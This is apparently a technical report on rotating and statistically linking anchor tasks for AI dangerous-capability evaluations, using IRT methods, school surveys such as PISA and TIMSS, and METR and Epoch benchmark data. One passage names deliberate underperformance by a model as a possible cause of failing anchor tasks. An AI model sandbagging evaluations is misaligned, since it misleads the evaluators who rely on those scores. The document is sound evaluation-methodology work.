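Old anchors also become more exposed with use, because each new model has to attempt them, often on its developer's own computers, where logs may keep a copy. School tests can limit this exposure by giving the anchors to only some test takers. Wiberg's *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating* describes a Swedish college admissions test that gives its separate 40-question anchor test to a small subsample. In four sittings of 40,000 to 75,000 participants each, about 1,000 to 5,300 people took the anchor. An AI evaluator can't do the same, because a model is a single test taker and has no subsample to draw.

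The fourth premise is true, but it leaves out the precision lost by keeping the same anchors. When the leading models are four logits above a block of twenty anchors, the standard error of their ability estimates is about 1.7 logits. A link between the old and new anchors would have to be very poor to add more error than that.

### The case for harder anchors

The argument for replacement starts from the loss of information:

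1. An anchor is informative only about models whose ability is near its difficulty.
2. The leading models will soon move well beyond any given anchor.
3. Harder anchors restore the lost information.
4. The harder anchors measure the same ability, and evaluators can place them on the old scale.

The Rasch formula supports the first and third premises, and recent AI progress supports the second. The argument is most likely to fail at the fourth. The first requirement Moses lists for treating scores from two test forms as interchangeable is that the forms measure the same thing, and a harder task often differs from an easier one in more than difficulty.

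*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from public benchmarks. Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but differed by more than 20% on the harder SuperGPQA. The researchers present this as a difference in capability that GPQA was too easy to show. That may be right, but SuperGPQA also covers 285 graduate disciplines, while GPQA covers only biology, physics and chemistry, so some of the gap could come from the added subjects.

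PISA faces the same ambiguity whenever it revises its framework, the document that sets out what a test should cover. The OECD warns that changes in mathematics results between 2018 and 2022 partly reflect how well students did on skills that the newer framework emphasises. According to the UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England*, the 2025 science framework merged two earlier competencies and added a new one, which includes judging whether scientific information is credible.

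Changing what the anchors measure may be desirable. If models start to carry out whole attacks without help, tasks about isolated steps no longer cover the main threat. But evaluators should start a separate scale for the new skill. If they add the new tasks to the old scale, a change in the test could look like a sudden jump in capability.

Saturation makes it harder to keep the anchors representative of the whole test, because some topics saturate sooner than others. If evaluators always retire the easiest anchors and add whatever hard tasks they have, a cyber set that began with five topics may end up mostly about one or two. Where the aim is only to make the test harder, evaluators can reduce this risk by fixing the number of anchors per topic in advance and replacing each retired anchor with a harder one on the same topic.

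### How long an anchor lasts

How long an old anchor can be kept before a new one is needed depends on how fast models improve. If an anchor is informative enough while a model solves it between 10% and 90% of the time, it covers abilities from 2.2 logits below its difficulty to 2.2 logits above, a range of 4.4 logits. If the leading models gain 3 logits a year, an illustrative figure, they pass through this range in about 18 months.

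To link two anchor sets well, an evaluator needs models for which both sets are informative. If the new set is d logits harder than the old one, the two ranges overlap by 4.4 − d logits:

| How much harder the new set is | Shared range | Time the leading models spend in it | Time between new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 3.4 logits | 14 months | 4 months |
| 2 logits | 2.4 logits | 10 months | 8 months |
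| 3 logits | 1.4 logits | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 logits | 0.4 logits | under 2 months | 16 months |
| 5 logits | none | none | 20 months |

The last column assumes that evaluators introduce new sets as fast as models improve. Small steps in difficulty leave plenty of time for linking but require a new set and a new link every few months. Large steps require fewer links, but evaluators have to complete each one quickly.

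If the new anchors are 2 logits harder than the old ones, the best time to link the two sets is when the leading models solve about 73% of the old anchors and 27% of the new ones. Both sets then provide almost 80% of their maximum information.

If the new set is 5 logits harder than the old one, the leading models solve more than 90% of the old set for over two months before they solve 10% of the new one. No model would score between 10% and 90% on both sets. A model halfway between them would solve 92% of one and 8% of the other, so each task would still provide some information, but only 28% of the maximum. Adding a set of intermediate difficulty would usually be better.

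The 10–90% rule is a convention, and a stricter one shortens all these periods. If an anchor counts as informative only between 20% and 80%, it lasts through 2.8 logits of growth, or about 11 months. Growth may also be faster than 3 logits a year. The gap in CAISI's April comparison, 2.6 logits in eight months, is equivalent to 3.9 a year. At that rate, the 18 months under the 10–90% rule would shrink to less than 14, and the overlap for a step of 2 logits from 10 months to about 7.

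However, evaluators can also make the link with models that trail the leading ones. A model eight months behind enters the shared range eight months later, so for a step of 2 logits it would extend the time for linking from 10 months to about 18. Evaluators can also rerun older models that are still available. Models whose weights they hold are a safer choice, because developers withdraw closed models from service.

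### Tasks that no model can solve yet

Writing very hard tasks now saves time later, but it doesn't provide calibrated anchors. A task that no model solves has no finite difficulty estimate, just as a model that solves every task has no finite ability estimate.

Suppose five models with ability 4 each attempt a new task once and all fail. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the task's difficulty is above about 4.2, but it may be 5 or 15. The task may also be broken, so that no model could pass it. A human expert can rule that out by solving the task, but this doesn't show how hard it is for a model. The time the expert needed is only a rough guide, as METR's data showed.

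If a task is 5 logits above the ability of the current leading models, they will solve it 10% of the time after gaining 2.8 logits, which takes about 11 months at 3 logits a year. Until then, the task contributes little to a link. A useful reserve therefore needs tasks with a range of difficulties, including many that the leading models already solve occasionally.

Evaluators can calibrate the reserve tasks during regular testing. In a design that Moses calls item pre-equating, test takers answer new questions alongside the regular ones, but the new questions don't count towards their scores. The analyst estimates the new questions' difficulty from these answers and can then use the questions in later tests. One weakness in school testing is that a question may become harder or easier when it moves to another place in the test. This should matter less for models if each task starts in a fresh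 session.

### Comparing rotation designs

The simplest design is a fixed block, which needs no links but saturates. Wholesale replacement retires the entire set at once. A stable core with a rotating part keeps some anchors permanently and replaces the rest. Staggered retirement has no permanent anchors and replaces a few at a time.

The table compares these designs, assuming that each always has twenty anchors, that the leading models gain 3 logits a year, and that every design except the fixed block uses fifteen new tasks a year. The standard errors describe how precisely the anchors measure the leading models and exclude linking error.

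| Design | Standard error of θ | Anchors kept at each change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed block, starting at 50% success | 0.45, rising to 1.7 after 16 months | all 20 |
| Replace all twenty every 16 months | 0.45 to 0.69 | none |
| Keep a core of ten, replace ten every 8 months | 0.63 to 0.71 once the core saturates | 10 |
| Replace the five easiest every 4 months | 0.51 to 0.54 | 15 |

Wholesale replacement measures the leading models well on average, but makes linking hard. The successive sets are 4 logits apart, so evaluators have less than two months to run both on the leading models, and a single delay could leave the two sets without a common scale. Wholesale replacement does help with security, because if an entire set leaks, evaluators can drop it without working out which tasks are still safe.

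Keeping a stable core and rotating the other anchors is a compromise that works less well when models improve fast. Once the core saturates, half of the test adds almost nothing to the measurement of the leading models. The anchors that stay in place at each change are then the saturated ones, so they can't link the old rotating part to the new one for these models. To make that link, evaluators would have to run the outgoing anchors once more alongside the incoming ones.

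A saturated core can still measure weaker models and expose faults in the testing. If a leading model fails tasks that its predecessor always solved, the cause is more likely to be refusals, a broken tool or deliberate underperformance than a loss of skill. Five anchors might be enough for this check, and evaluators wouldn't need to count them towards the leading models' scores.

Staggered retirement looks best in this comparison. Each group of five anchors enters when the leading models solve about 18% of it and leaves when they solve about 92%. At each change, most of the remaining fifteen anchors are still informative. The design is harder to administer because the set changes three times a year and developers may not all test at the same time. If two developers run different versions, comparing their results depends on the anchors the versions share. The design also produces more links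 between versions, and errors can build up over a long series of links.

A sensible arrangement might therefore be to retire most anchors in stages and keep a handful permanently as a check on the test itself. This arrangement depends on a steady supply of new tasks. If experts can't write fifteen a year, evaluators will have to keep some anchors longer than they would like.

### Generating tasks when a model leaves the range

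Evaluators could also wait until a model outgrows the anchors and then produce new ones near its level. Wang and colleagues tested such a method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, on refusing harmful requests, avoiding unnecessary refusals, following detailed instructions and resisting pressure to agree with the user. None of these is a dangerous capability, but its calibration rule could apply more widely.

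The researchers estimated the difficulties of the original anchors from the results of a reference panel of nine models, then kept those difficulties fixed. A new model first takes only the original anchors. If its estimated ability lies outside the panel's range, the method generates new tasks that the model solves about half the time. The reference panel also attempts these tasks, and the analyst estimates their difficulties while holding the panel's abilities fixed. Finally, the analyst re-estimates the new model's ability using the original anchors and the new tasks together.

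This rule lets the scale grow without moving the old anchors. It relies on what the researchers call a coverage assumption, that the abilities of the reference panel span those of the models under test. They acknowledge that future models may break this assumption. In their own trial of five outside models in four categories, seven of the twenty results fell outside the panel's range.

The new tasks are meant to deal with such cases, but their calibration still depends on the old panel. On refusing harmful requests, one model had an estimated ability of about 3.3 after the new tasks were added, while the strongest panel member was at 1.05. The Rasch formula gives that panel member a success rate of about 10% on a task with difficulty 3.3, or about four successes in the 40 attempts the researchers used, which is enough for a rough estimate of the task's difficulty. On a task 5 logits above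 its ability, the same panel member would probably fail all 40 attempts. Panel members therefore need replacing as models improve, just as anchors do.

The published standard errors probably understate the uncertainty. They were calculated as if the task difficulties were known exactly. For six of the seven out-of-range results, the researchers estimated ability twice from the new tasks and the old anchors, once with all the anchors and once with only those that an adaptive procedure had selected. The two estimates differed by up to 0.6 logits, although none of the reported standard errors was above 0.05.

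Generating hazardous tasks on demand also poses practical problems. Calibrating 50 new tasks on nine models, with 40 attempts per model at each task, takes 18,000 runs, which is manageable for short questions but very expensive for tasks that last hours. An automatic generator of realistic hazardous tasks would need strong security. Tasks that suit one developer's model become shared anchors only after the other developers' models have attempted them. On-demand generation may therefore work better as an emergency supplement to scheduled rotation than as a replacement.

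### How school surveys divide old and new questions

PISA replaces questions unevenly across subjects. It tests reading, mathematics and science in every round but examines one of them in more detail. OECD's *What is PISA* explains that each subject is examined in detail every nine or ten years, while trend results for all three appear every three or four years.

Mathematics was the main subject in PISA 2022. The computer-based test had 74 link questions from earlier rounds and 160 new ones, according to the University of Latvia's *PISA 2022 pamatpētījuma publicētie jaunie matemātikas uzdevumi*, a guide to the questions released from that round. About 32% of the mathematics pool therefore came from earlier rounds. Reading, a minor subject that year, changed much less. According to OECD's *Scaling PISA data* (2023), the organisers released some of the 2018 questions and reassembled the affected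 groups from those that remained, with as few changes as possible.

These remain the most recent detailed counts. OECD's *Reader's guide* to the 2025 results listed that round's technical report as forthcoming.

The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which tests pupils in their fourth and eighth years of school, has staggered the retirement of its questions more regularly. In both its 2015 and 2019 rounds, it divided each subject's questions into 14 blocks, keeping eight from earlier rounds and replacing six.

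The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) runs two assessments so that it doesn't have to choose between continuity and relevance. The long-term trend assessment has kept largely the same content for decades, apart from an overhaul in 2004. NAEP updates the main assessment's frameworks from time to time to keep up with what schools teach, and it releases and replaces some of the questions after a round. Even the long-term results have been hard to keep comparable, most famously when reading scores fell implausibly in 1986.

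### Which of these practices carry over to AI

School surveys face much less time pressure to retire questions, because the ability of school populations changes slowly. The OECD reports that average mathematics scores in its member countries fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025. Schleicher's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports a 7-point fall in science over the same decade.

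PISA's designers set its scale so that one standard deviation among students in OECD countries was about 100 points. If that equals roughly one logit, the fall in mathematics is 0.2 logits in ten years. Models that gain 3 logits a year are changing more than a hundred times as fast. At the PISA rate, the success rate on a typical question would stay between 10% and 90% for well over a century.

PISA and TIMSS replace questions mainly to protect secrecy and keep the content up to date, so the proportions they retain provide little guidance on how quickly to rotate AI anchors. PISA is moving to a four-year cycle after 2025, according to K-12 Dive. Over four years, the leading AI models would gain 12 logits, enough to saturate several successive anchor sets.

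Trying out anchors about a year before use, as PISA does with its questions, would also be too slow. British schools took part in the PISA field trial in March 2024, and English pupils sat the main test between February and May 2025. If evaluators tried out anchors that the leading models solved half the time and then waited a year to use them, the leading models by then would solve them about 95% of the time. To reach 50% after a year, an anchor would need a success rate of about 5% in the trial, which is too low to estimate well from a few attempts. With a four-month interval, the trial success rate could be 27%, which is far more practical.

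The advice on content balance carries over almost unchanged, but the advice on numbers needs some care. Wiberg cites a recommended range of 20 to 60 anchor questions. A link depends on how many informative anchors the old and new sets share, which a percentage alone doesn't show. PISA kept only 32% of its mathematics questions, but that was 74 questions. An AI anchor set with the same percentage would need 64 tasks to keep 20. If evaluators replaced only a quarter of the tasks at a time, 27 would be enough. But with only a few models taking both sets, 20 shared tasks would probably be too few, as in the earlier comparison of two developers.

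Wiberg also discusses four established rules for planning links. Two are to keep down the number of links, both between successive tests and back to the original one. Another is to link tests given in the same season, because their takers are more alike. The last is to avoid linking to the same old test too often. Research that Wiberg summarises found that using a single old test for every link produced the most drift, while using two or three gave steadier results.

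These rules favour a mixture of anchor ages over a single permanent core. The seasonal rule may have a parallel in AI. If a new training method changes which tasks are hard for models, evaluators should avoid basing a link entirely on the first few models trained that way.

### What to do with retired anchors

School surveys publish some of their questions so that parents, teachers and researchers can see what a score means. The OECD's *Released items from the PISA 2022 computer-based mathematics assessment* (2023) contains ten questions with screenshots, and the OECD also put interactive versions online. *PISA 2025* (2026) explains that the OECD did the same with science questions after the latest round.

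But these releases are small. The ten mathematics questions were about 4% of the 2022 pool. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) says that the test items in the German part of PISA 2025 remain unpublished, apart from samples. An unpublished question can be reused in a later round or help to check an old link, but students may already have seen a published one in class.

Retiring a hazardous anchor is not a sufficient reason to publish it. Even if every leading model solves the task, so that it arguably no longer contains much of a secret, the safeguards on developers' public models are meant to stop them from giving such answers to everyone. Publishing the task with its marking scheme would get round those safeguards.

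A cyber task based on a software flaw could become safe to release once the owners of affected systems have fixed the flaw, but a task about making a pathogen more dangerous could stay hazardous indefinitely. People who know the field should therefore decide whether to release a task, and that decision should be separate from the decision to retire it.

Evaluators can still give the public some idea of what the anchors measured by publishing the number of tasks per topic, their difficulties, the success rates over time and a few harmless examples in the same format. Independent experts with suitable clearance could inspect the actual tasks and report whether the old and new sets seem to test the same skill. Such inspection is weaker than open publication because outsiders have to trust the inspectors.

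Retired anchors need the same protection as active ones, and evaluators must still be able to run them. The text and marking scheme may be enough for a written question, but the archive for a task in which a model breaks into a simulated network has to include the network, tools, scoring software, and limits on time and tokens. If evaluators later suspect a mistake in a link, they can run the old and new anchors on the same models and estimate the link again.

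## Linking an old anchor set to a new one

When evaluators replace some of their anchors, the ones they keep can connect the old scale to the new one. The new scale has its own zero point, such as the average difficulty of the new set. If the new set is harder, each retained anchor will have a lower difficulty on the new scale. The size of the drop shows how far apart the two zero points are.

### Estimating the shift from retained tasks

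The simplest link takes four steps:

1. In the first period, models attempt the old set, and the analyst estimates the difficulty of each task.
2. In the second period, newer models attempt the new set, including the retained anchors. The analyst estimates all the difficulties again from these results alone.
3. For each retained anchor, the analyst subtracts the new difficulty from the old one.
4. The average of these differences is the shift. The analyst adds it to every ability and difficulty on the new scale.

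Here is an example with four retained anchors:

| Retained anchor | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | −1.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 2.1 |
| Average | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.0 |

The shift is 2.0 logits, so a model with an ability of 0.5 on the new scale has an ability of 2.5 on the old one.

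If the Rasch model fitted perfectly and the analyst had unlimited data, all four differences would be 2.0, and one retained anchor would be enough. In practice, a task can become easier or harder relative to the others. *The Computation of Equating Errors in International Surveys in Education* (Monseur and Berezner, 2007) mentions possible causes such as small changes to a question, its position in the test and changes in what schools teach. An AI task might shift because developers have trained their models heavily on one kind of software flaw.

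### The error from the choice of tasks

In the example, an evaluator who had kept only the second anchor would have estimated a shift of 1.3 logits, and one who had kept only the third would have estimated 2.5. To measure this uncertainty, we can treat the retained anchors as a sample of all the tasks that the evaluators might have kept. If the differences are independent and have a standard deviation of s, the average of n differences has a standard error of

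linking error = s / √n

With s = 0.5 logits and 16 anchors, the linking error is 0.125 logits. The 95% interval for the shift then extends about 0.25 logits either way, or roughly one month of progress if models gain 3 logits a year.

Sixteen anchors may contain much less information than this if they are related. Suppose they form four families of four tasks, each family built around its own simulated network, and the tasks in a family always shift together. The analyst then has only four independent differences, and the linking error doubles to 0.5/√4 = 0.25 logits. If only half of the variance is shared within a family, the error is about 0.20. Adding tasks to the same four families would help little, so evaluators should try to retain anchors from many families.

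The formula doesn't account for a change that makes every anchor easier by the same amount, because that doesn't affect the spread of the differences.

When few models take the tasks, the differences can also vary a lot by chance, even if no task has shifted in difficulty. If ten models attempt an anchor once each and about half succeed, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.63 logits, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.89 logits.

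*Linking Error Estimation in Stocking–Lord Linking* (Robitzsch, 2024) shows how to subtract the expected contribution of this noise, which the analyst would otherwise count twice, once in the linking error and once in the ordinary standard error. If the noise accounts for the entire spread, the corrected linking error is zero. But with only ten models, a zero would be weak evidence that the tasks were stable.

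Linking error matters more for the average of a group of models than for a single model. If the standard error of one new model's ability is 0.52 logits, a linking error of 0.125 raises it only to 0.53. But every model on the new scale has the same linking error, so averaging over many models doesn't reduce it. For the average ability of ten models, the standard error would rise from 0.16 to 0.21, or to 0.30 if the anchors form the four families.

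The effect can be much larger in school surveys, which average over thousands of pupils. Monseur and Berezner cite Sheehan and Mislevy's 1988 analysis of the US national assessment, NAEP, in which including uncertainty from the link raised the standard errors of changes by about 2% for individuals and about 200% for groups. A fall in nine-year-olds' average reading score was about three standard errors if the analysts ignored this uncertainty, but only one if they included it.

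Choosing tasks introduces error even if evaluators keep all the old anchors, unless they care only about those particular tasks. Monseur and Berezner argue this for school tests, because the point of a test is to learn what pupils can do on similar questions they haven't seen. The same holds for dangerous capabilities, since attackers will not restrict themselves to the tasks in the anchor set.

### Other ways to calculate the link

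Characteristic-curve linking matches expected scores instead of averaging difficulties. For any ability, the analyst can add up a model's chances of solving each retained task, which gives its expected number of successes. The old and new task parameters each produce a curve of expected successes against ability. The widely used Stocking–Lord method chooses a change of unit u and a shift c that bring the curves as close together as possible, by minimising

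H(u, c) = Σ w(θ) [T_old(uθ + c) − T_new(θ)]²

where T is the expected number of successes, w(θ) is a weight and the sum runs over a range of abilities on the new scale. A task that nearly every model solves may have a badly estimated difficulty, but it hardly affects the expected score at the abilities of interest. It can therefore do less damage here than in a simple average.

The change of unit is needed for the two-parameter model, in which tasks have different slopes, and it brings an additional error. Robitzsch (2023), in *Linking Error in the 2PL Model*, derives this error for a method that averages the changes in difficulty and in the logarithm of the slope. If these two kinds of change are unrelated, the linking error for the new group's average ability is

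√[(s_b² + D² s_a²) / n]

Here s_b and s_a are the standard deviations of the changes in difficulty and log slope, and D is the distance between the new group's average ability and the average difficulty of the retained anchors. With 16 anchors, s_b = 0.5 and s_a = 0.3, the error is 0.125 if D is zero but almost 0.20 if the new models average 2 units above the anchors. An anchor set close to saturation therefore makes both the link and the ability estimates less precise.

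In joint calibration, the analyst puts the results from both periods into one calculation and gives each retained task a single difficulty. This uses all the data, but the estimates for old models can change whenever new results arrive. Developers may object if a new estimate puts last year's model above a danger threshold that it was previously estimated to be below.

The third alternative is to hold the old difficulties fixed, as in the anchoring procedure described earlier. This leaves published results for old models unchanged, but any retained task whose difficulty has shifted keeps its outdated value. Robitzsch shows that if only difficulties have shifted, the linking error under this method is at least s/√n, and it is larger when the calculation weights tasks unequally.

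With all of these methods, the estimated shift depends on which tasks the evaluators retained. Analysts can measure this dependence for any of the methods with the jackknife, which repeats the whole link with one anchor left out each time. In the example with four anchors, the shift becomes 1.97, 2.23, 1.83 and 1.97 logits. The standard jackknife formula then gives a linking error of 0.25, the same as s/√n. If the anchors come in families, analysts should leave out a whole family at a time.

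### How PISA estimates its linking error

Until 2012, PISA estimated linking error as s/√n, where n is the number of shared questions and s is the standard deviation of the changes in their difficulty between rounds. Of the 138 reading questions in the 2000 round, 28 appeared again in 2003. The variance of the changes was 0.0475, so s was about 0.22 logits and the linking error was 0.041 logits, or 3.75 points on PISA's scale.

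Monseur and Berezner objected that the 28 questions were not independent. The questions belonged to eight units, each based on a single text, and those in the same unit tended to shift together. Accounting for this raised the error to 0.062 logits, or between 5 and 6 points.

They also pointed to evidence that the linking error differs between countries, although PISA reported a single international figure. A question may become easier in one country because its schools have started to teach the topic. An anchor task might similarly become easier only for one developer's models, so a single linking error could be too small for some developers and too large for others.

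Another survey, TIMSS, left linking error out of its standard errors when Monseur and Berezner were writing. It reported a significant rise of 9 points in mathematics for Cyprus between 1995 and 1999, followed by a significant fall of 17 points by 2003. The changes may have been real, but the choice of link questions could also have produced them. Martin, Mullis and colleagues later described a way to estimate linking error for TIMSS and its sister reading survey, PIRLS. The method covers both the replacement of questions and shifts in the questions that remain.

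In 2015 PISA moved to joint calibration with all the available data. According to *Evaluating item response theory linking and model fit for data from PISA* (2019), the reasons were concerns about the old linking approach and a desire to include more complex, interactive questions.

The method for estimating the linking error changed too. OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* explains that analysts recalculate each country's average from an earlier round on the new scale and compare it with the average on the original scale. Large differences mean a large linking error.

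Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, object that the new linking error is not a more general version of the old one. The old one describes how much a trend might differ if PISA had chosen different link questions. They argue that the new one reflects other kinds of uncertainty and errors in the statistical model.

If the recalculated averages all matched the originals exactly, the new linking error would be zero, even though a different selection of link questions might have produced a different trend. The new error is still useful because it shows how much old results depend on the method of analysis. For AI anchors, however, it could not replace an error based on the choice of tasks, and evaluators could reasonably publish both.

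### Running old models on new tasks

AI evaluators can also link two anchor sets by giving the new tasks to a model that took the old ones, then comparing its positions on the two scales. This works because a model with unchanged weights still has the same abilities years later. School testing can rarely use this method because students keep learning. The fifteen-year-olds tested in 2016, for example, have since grown up and learned more.

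If a model's ability is 1.2 on the old scale and −0.9 on the new one, the estimated shift between the scales is 2.1 logits. The analyst averages this estimate over several models. The two sets don't need to share any tasks, so evaluators could still link the scales after a leak had forced them to discard the entire old set.

Models now take the place of tasks in this calculation. If the implied shifts have a standard deviation of s across models, the linking error is s divided by the square root of the number of models. Closely related models may count as one, just as tasks from the same family do.

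The precision also depends on how many tasks each model attempts. Suppose five old models each solve about 73% of twenty old anchors and 27% of twenty new ones. Each model's implied shift has a standard error of about 0.71 logits, and the average of the five has a standard error of 0.32. The example with 16 retained anchors had a much smaller standard error of 0.125, although that figure left out the noise from having few models. Using both retained tasks and old models should give a better link than using either alone, and a large disagreement between the two estimates would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

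Old models become less useful for linking as the anchors get harder. A model 4 logits below the new anchors would have a 70% chance of failing all twenty, so the best models to use are fairly recent.

Developers may also have withdrawn the old models. Even if the weights are still available, the software that lets a model run commands or read files may have changed, and the model may perform better or worse as a result. Evaluators can check for this by rerunning the old model on some old tasks with the new software.

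Openly released models can't be withdrawn in this way, but they need a record on the old scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, audited the public evidence on 62 selected AI systems. It found METR time horizons for 26 of the 27 closed systems but for none of the 35 open ones. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open models, which would provide such a record.

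### Epoch's "Rosetta Stone"

The largest public example of linking through shared models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their statistical model is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of a single task. To fix the zero point and the unit, the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

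The dataset had 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark. The benchmarks can still be placed on one scale because many models were tested on several of them. If one group of models was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another group on the medium one and a hard one, the medium benchmark links the other two even if no model was tested on both. To strengthen these links, the researchers dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

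The study used whole-benchmark scores because results for individual questions often weren't available. This approach might appeal to developers who want to keep their tasks secret, since they would need to disclose only totals. But an analyst can't use totals to see whether particular tasks have shifted. The result also depends on how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice as much influence on the scale, even though the questions and answers were the same.

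The researchers checked how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks by randomly leaving some out, 100 times. In the main analysis, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year. Across the random selections, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the values lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the long-run trend seems fairly robust. Sudden changes are harder to identify. In simulated histories with no acceleration in progress, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

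The newest and hardest benchmarks had the least certain positions. Few models had done well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their estimated difficulties are probably too high. This is another case of the floor problem, and testing more weak models would not solve it.

A link can also depend on which developer's models are used to make it. Claude models scored higher than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If Claude models had been the only ones tested on both, SWE-bench Verified would have looked too easy and GeoBench too hard. Evaluators should therefore link secret anchor sets through models from several developers.

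### METR's change from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR revised its task suite in January 2026 without formally linking the old scale to the new one. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 of the original tasks, so only 102 stayed the same. It changed the task definition for 27 of the revised tasks, the estimate of how long the task takes a human for 13, and both for the other 13. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on.

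Because METR expresses difficulty in human working time, both versions report horizons in minutes, and it might seem that no conversion is necessary. But when METR tested models on the new suite, their horizons changed by very different amounts:

| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
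| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimated horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time of the best horizon fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

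The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but this is only weak evidence that the two versions agree, because METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their old horizons in both calculations.

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in version 1.0. Of the rest, some were no longer available, the oldest would have needed major changes to their tool-use software, and others had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR had run two models on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them, which shows why evaluators should run old models on new anchors while those models are still available.

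METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, it ran five models on the old suite with both. With Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher task scores with Vivaria, perhaps because its setup happened to suit them. On the new suite, each of three models had nearly the same horizon with either software. METR concluded that most of the overall change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

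The new horizons mostly lay within the old confidence intervals, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if the two suites had no tasks in common. METR notes that the intervals describe how much the results might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share many tasks. The two estimates should therefore be closer together than the intervals suggest.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different difficulty distribution, because it had no strict rules for selecting them. It considered the better suite worth a slight change in what the horizon measures. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured how long people take for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

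An analyst could recalculate each model's horizon from the 102 unchanged tasks alone. If the faster trend remained, the added and revised tasks could not be the whole explanation.

### When a constant shift is not enough

Costa used seven models that METR had tested on both versions to estimate the link between them:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon)

If the slope β is 1, every horizon changes by the same percentage, and the analyst needs only the constant α to convert one version to the other. Costa estimated a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390.

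If the slope is not 1, the unit of the scale has changed as well as its zero point. With a slope of 1.2, two models whose horizons are four doublings apart on the old suite (a factor of 16) would be 4.8 doublings apart on the new one (a factor of about 28). The same constant shift therefore could not convert both models' horizons correctly.

The slope also changes the apparent speed of progress. If horizons grow steadily on the old scale, they grow β times as fast on the new one. Dividing the old post-2023 doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, which is close to the 131 days METR found.

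For anchor sets on a logit scale, the same mistake could cause an error larger than the linking error. Suppose the true slope is 1.2 but the analyst assumes it is 1. If the conversion is right for one model, it will be wrong by 0.4 logits for another that is 2 logits stronger on the old scale. The linking error of 0.125 in the example with 16 anchors would not reflect this error.

Costa's estimate should be treated with some caution because the lower end of the interval is barely above 1 and the estimate uses only seven models. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result doesn't depend on any single model. The same method gives a slope of about 1.26 for the seven pairs in METR's January table. The difference may be because Costa froze his data in August, after METR's March correction had lowered the horizons of recent models.

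Costa used ordinary least squares, which treats the old horizons as exact, although their confidence intervals are wide. Random errors in the old values would normally make the estimated slope too small, but the two versions share tasks, so their errors are related and the direction of the bias is less clear. He suggests a method that allows for errors in both versions.

With seven models, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models, assuming the same noise and spread of abilities. A wider spread would reduce this number considerably, because doubling the spread improves the precision of the slope about as much as quadrupling the number of models. Evaluators should therefore link the sets using both weak and strong models, as long as none is at the floor or ceiling of either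 set.

Whether a constant shift is enough can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in logits but 1.31 in raw percentages, so a constant shift would look acceptable in logits but wrong in percentages. Even in logits, six models were too few to rule out a slope fairly far from 1, and MMLU-Pro also changed the kind of reasoning required.

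### Fitting the scale with few, similar models

Linking anchor sets requires reasonably good estimates of task difficulty, which are hard to get from a handful of models. Jiang and colleagues compared four estimation methods under 18,000 conditions in simulations based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods sometimes became impractical for very large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but they could give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a normal distribution.

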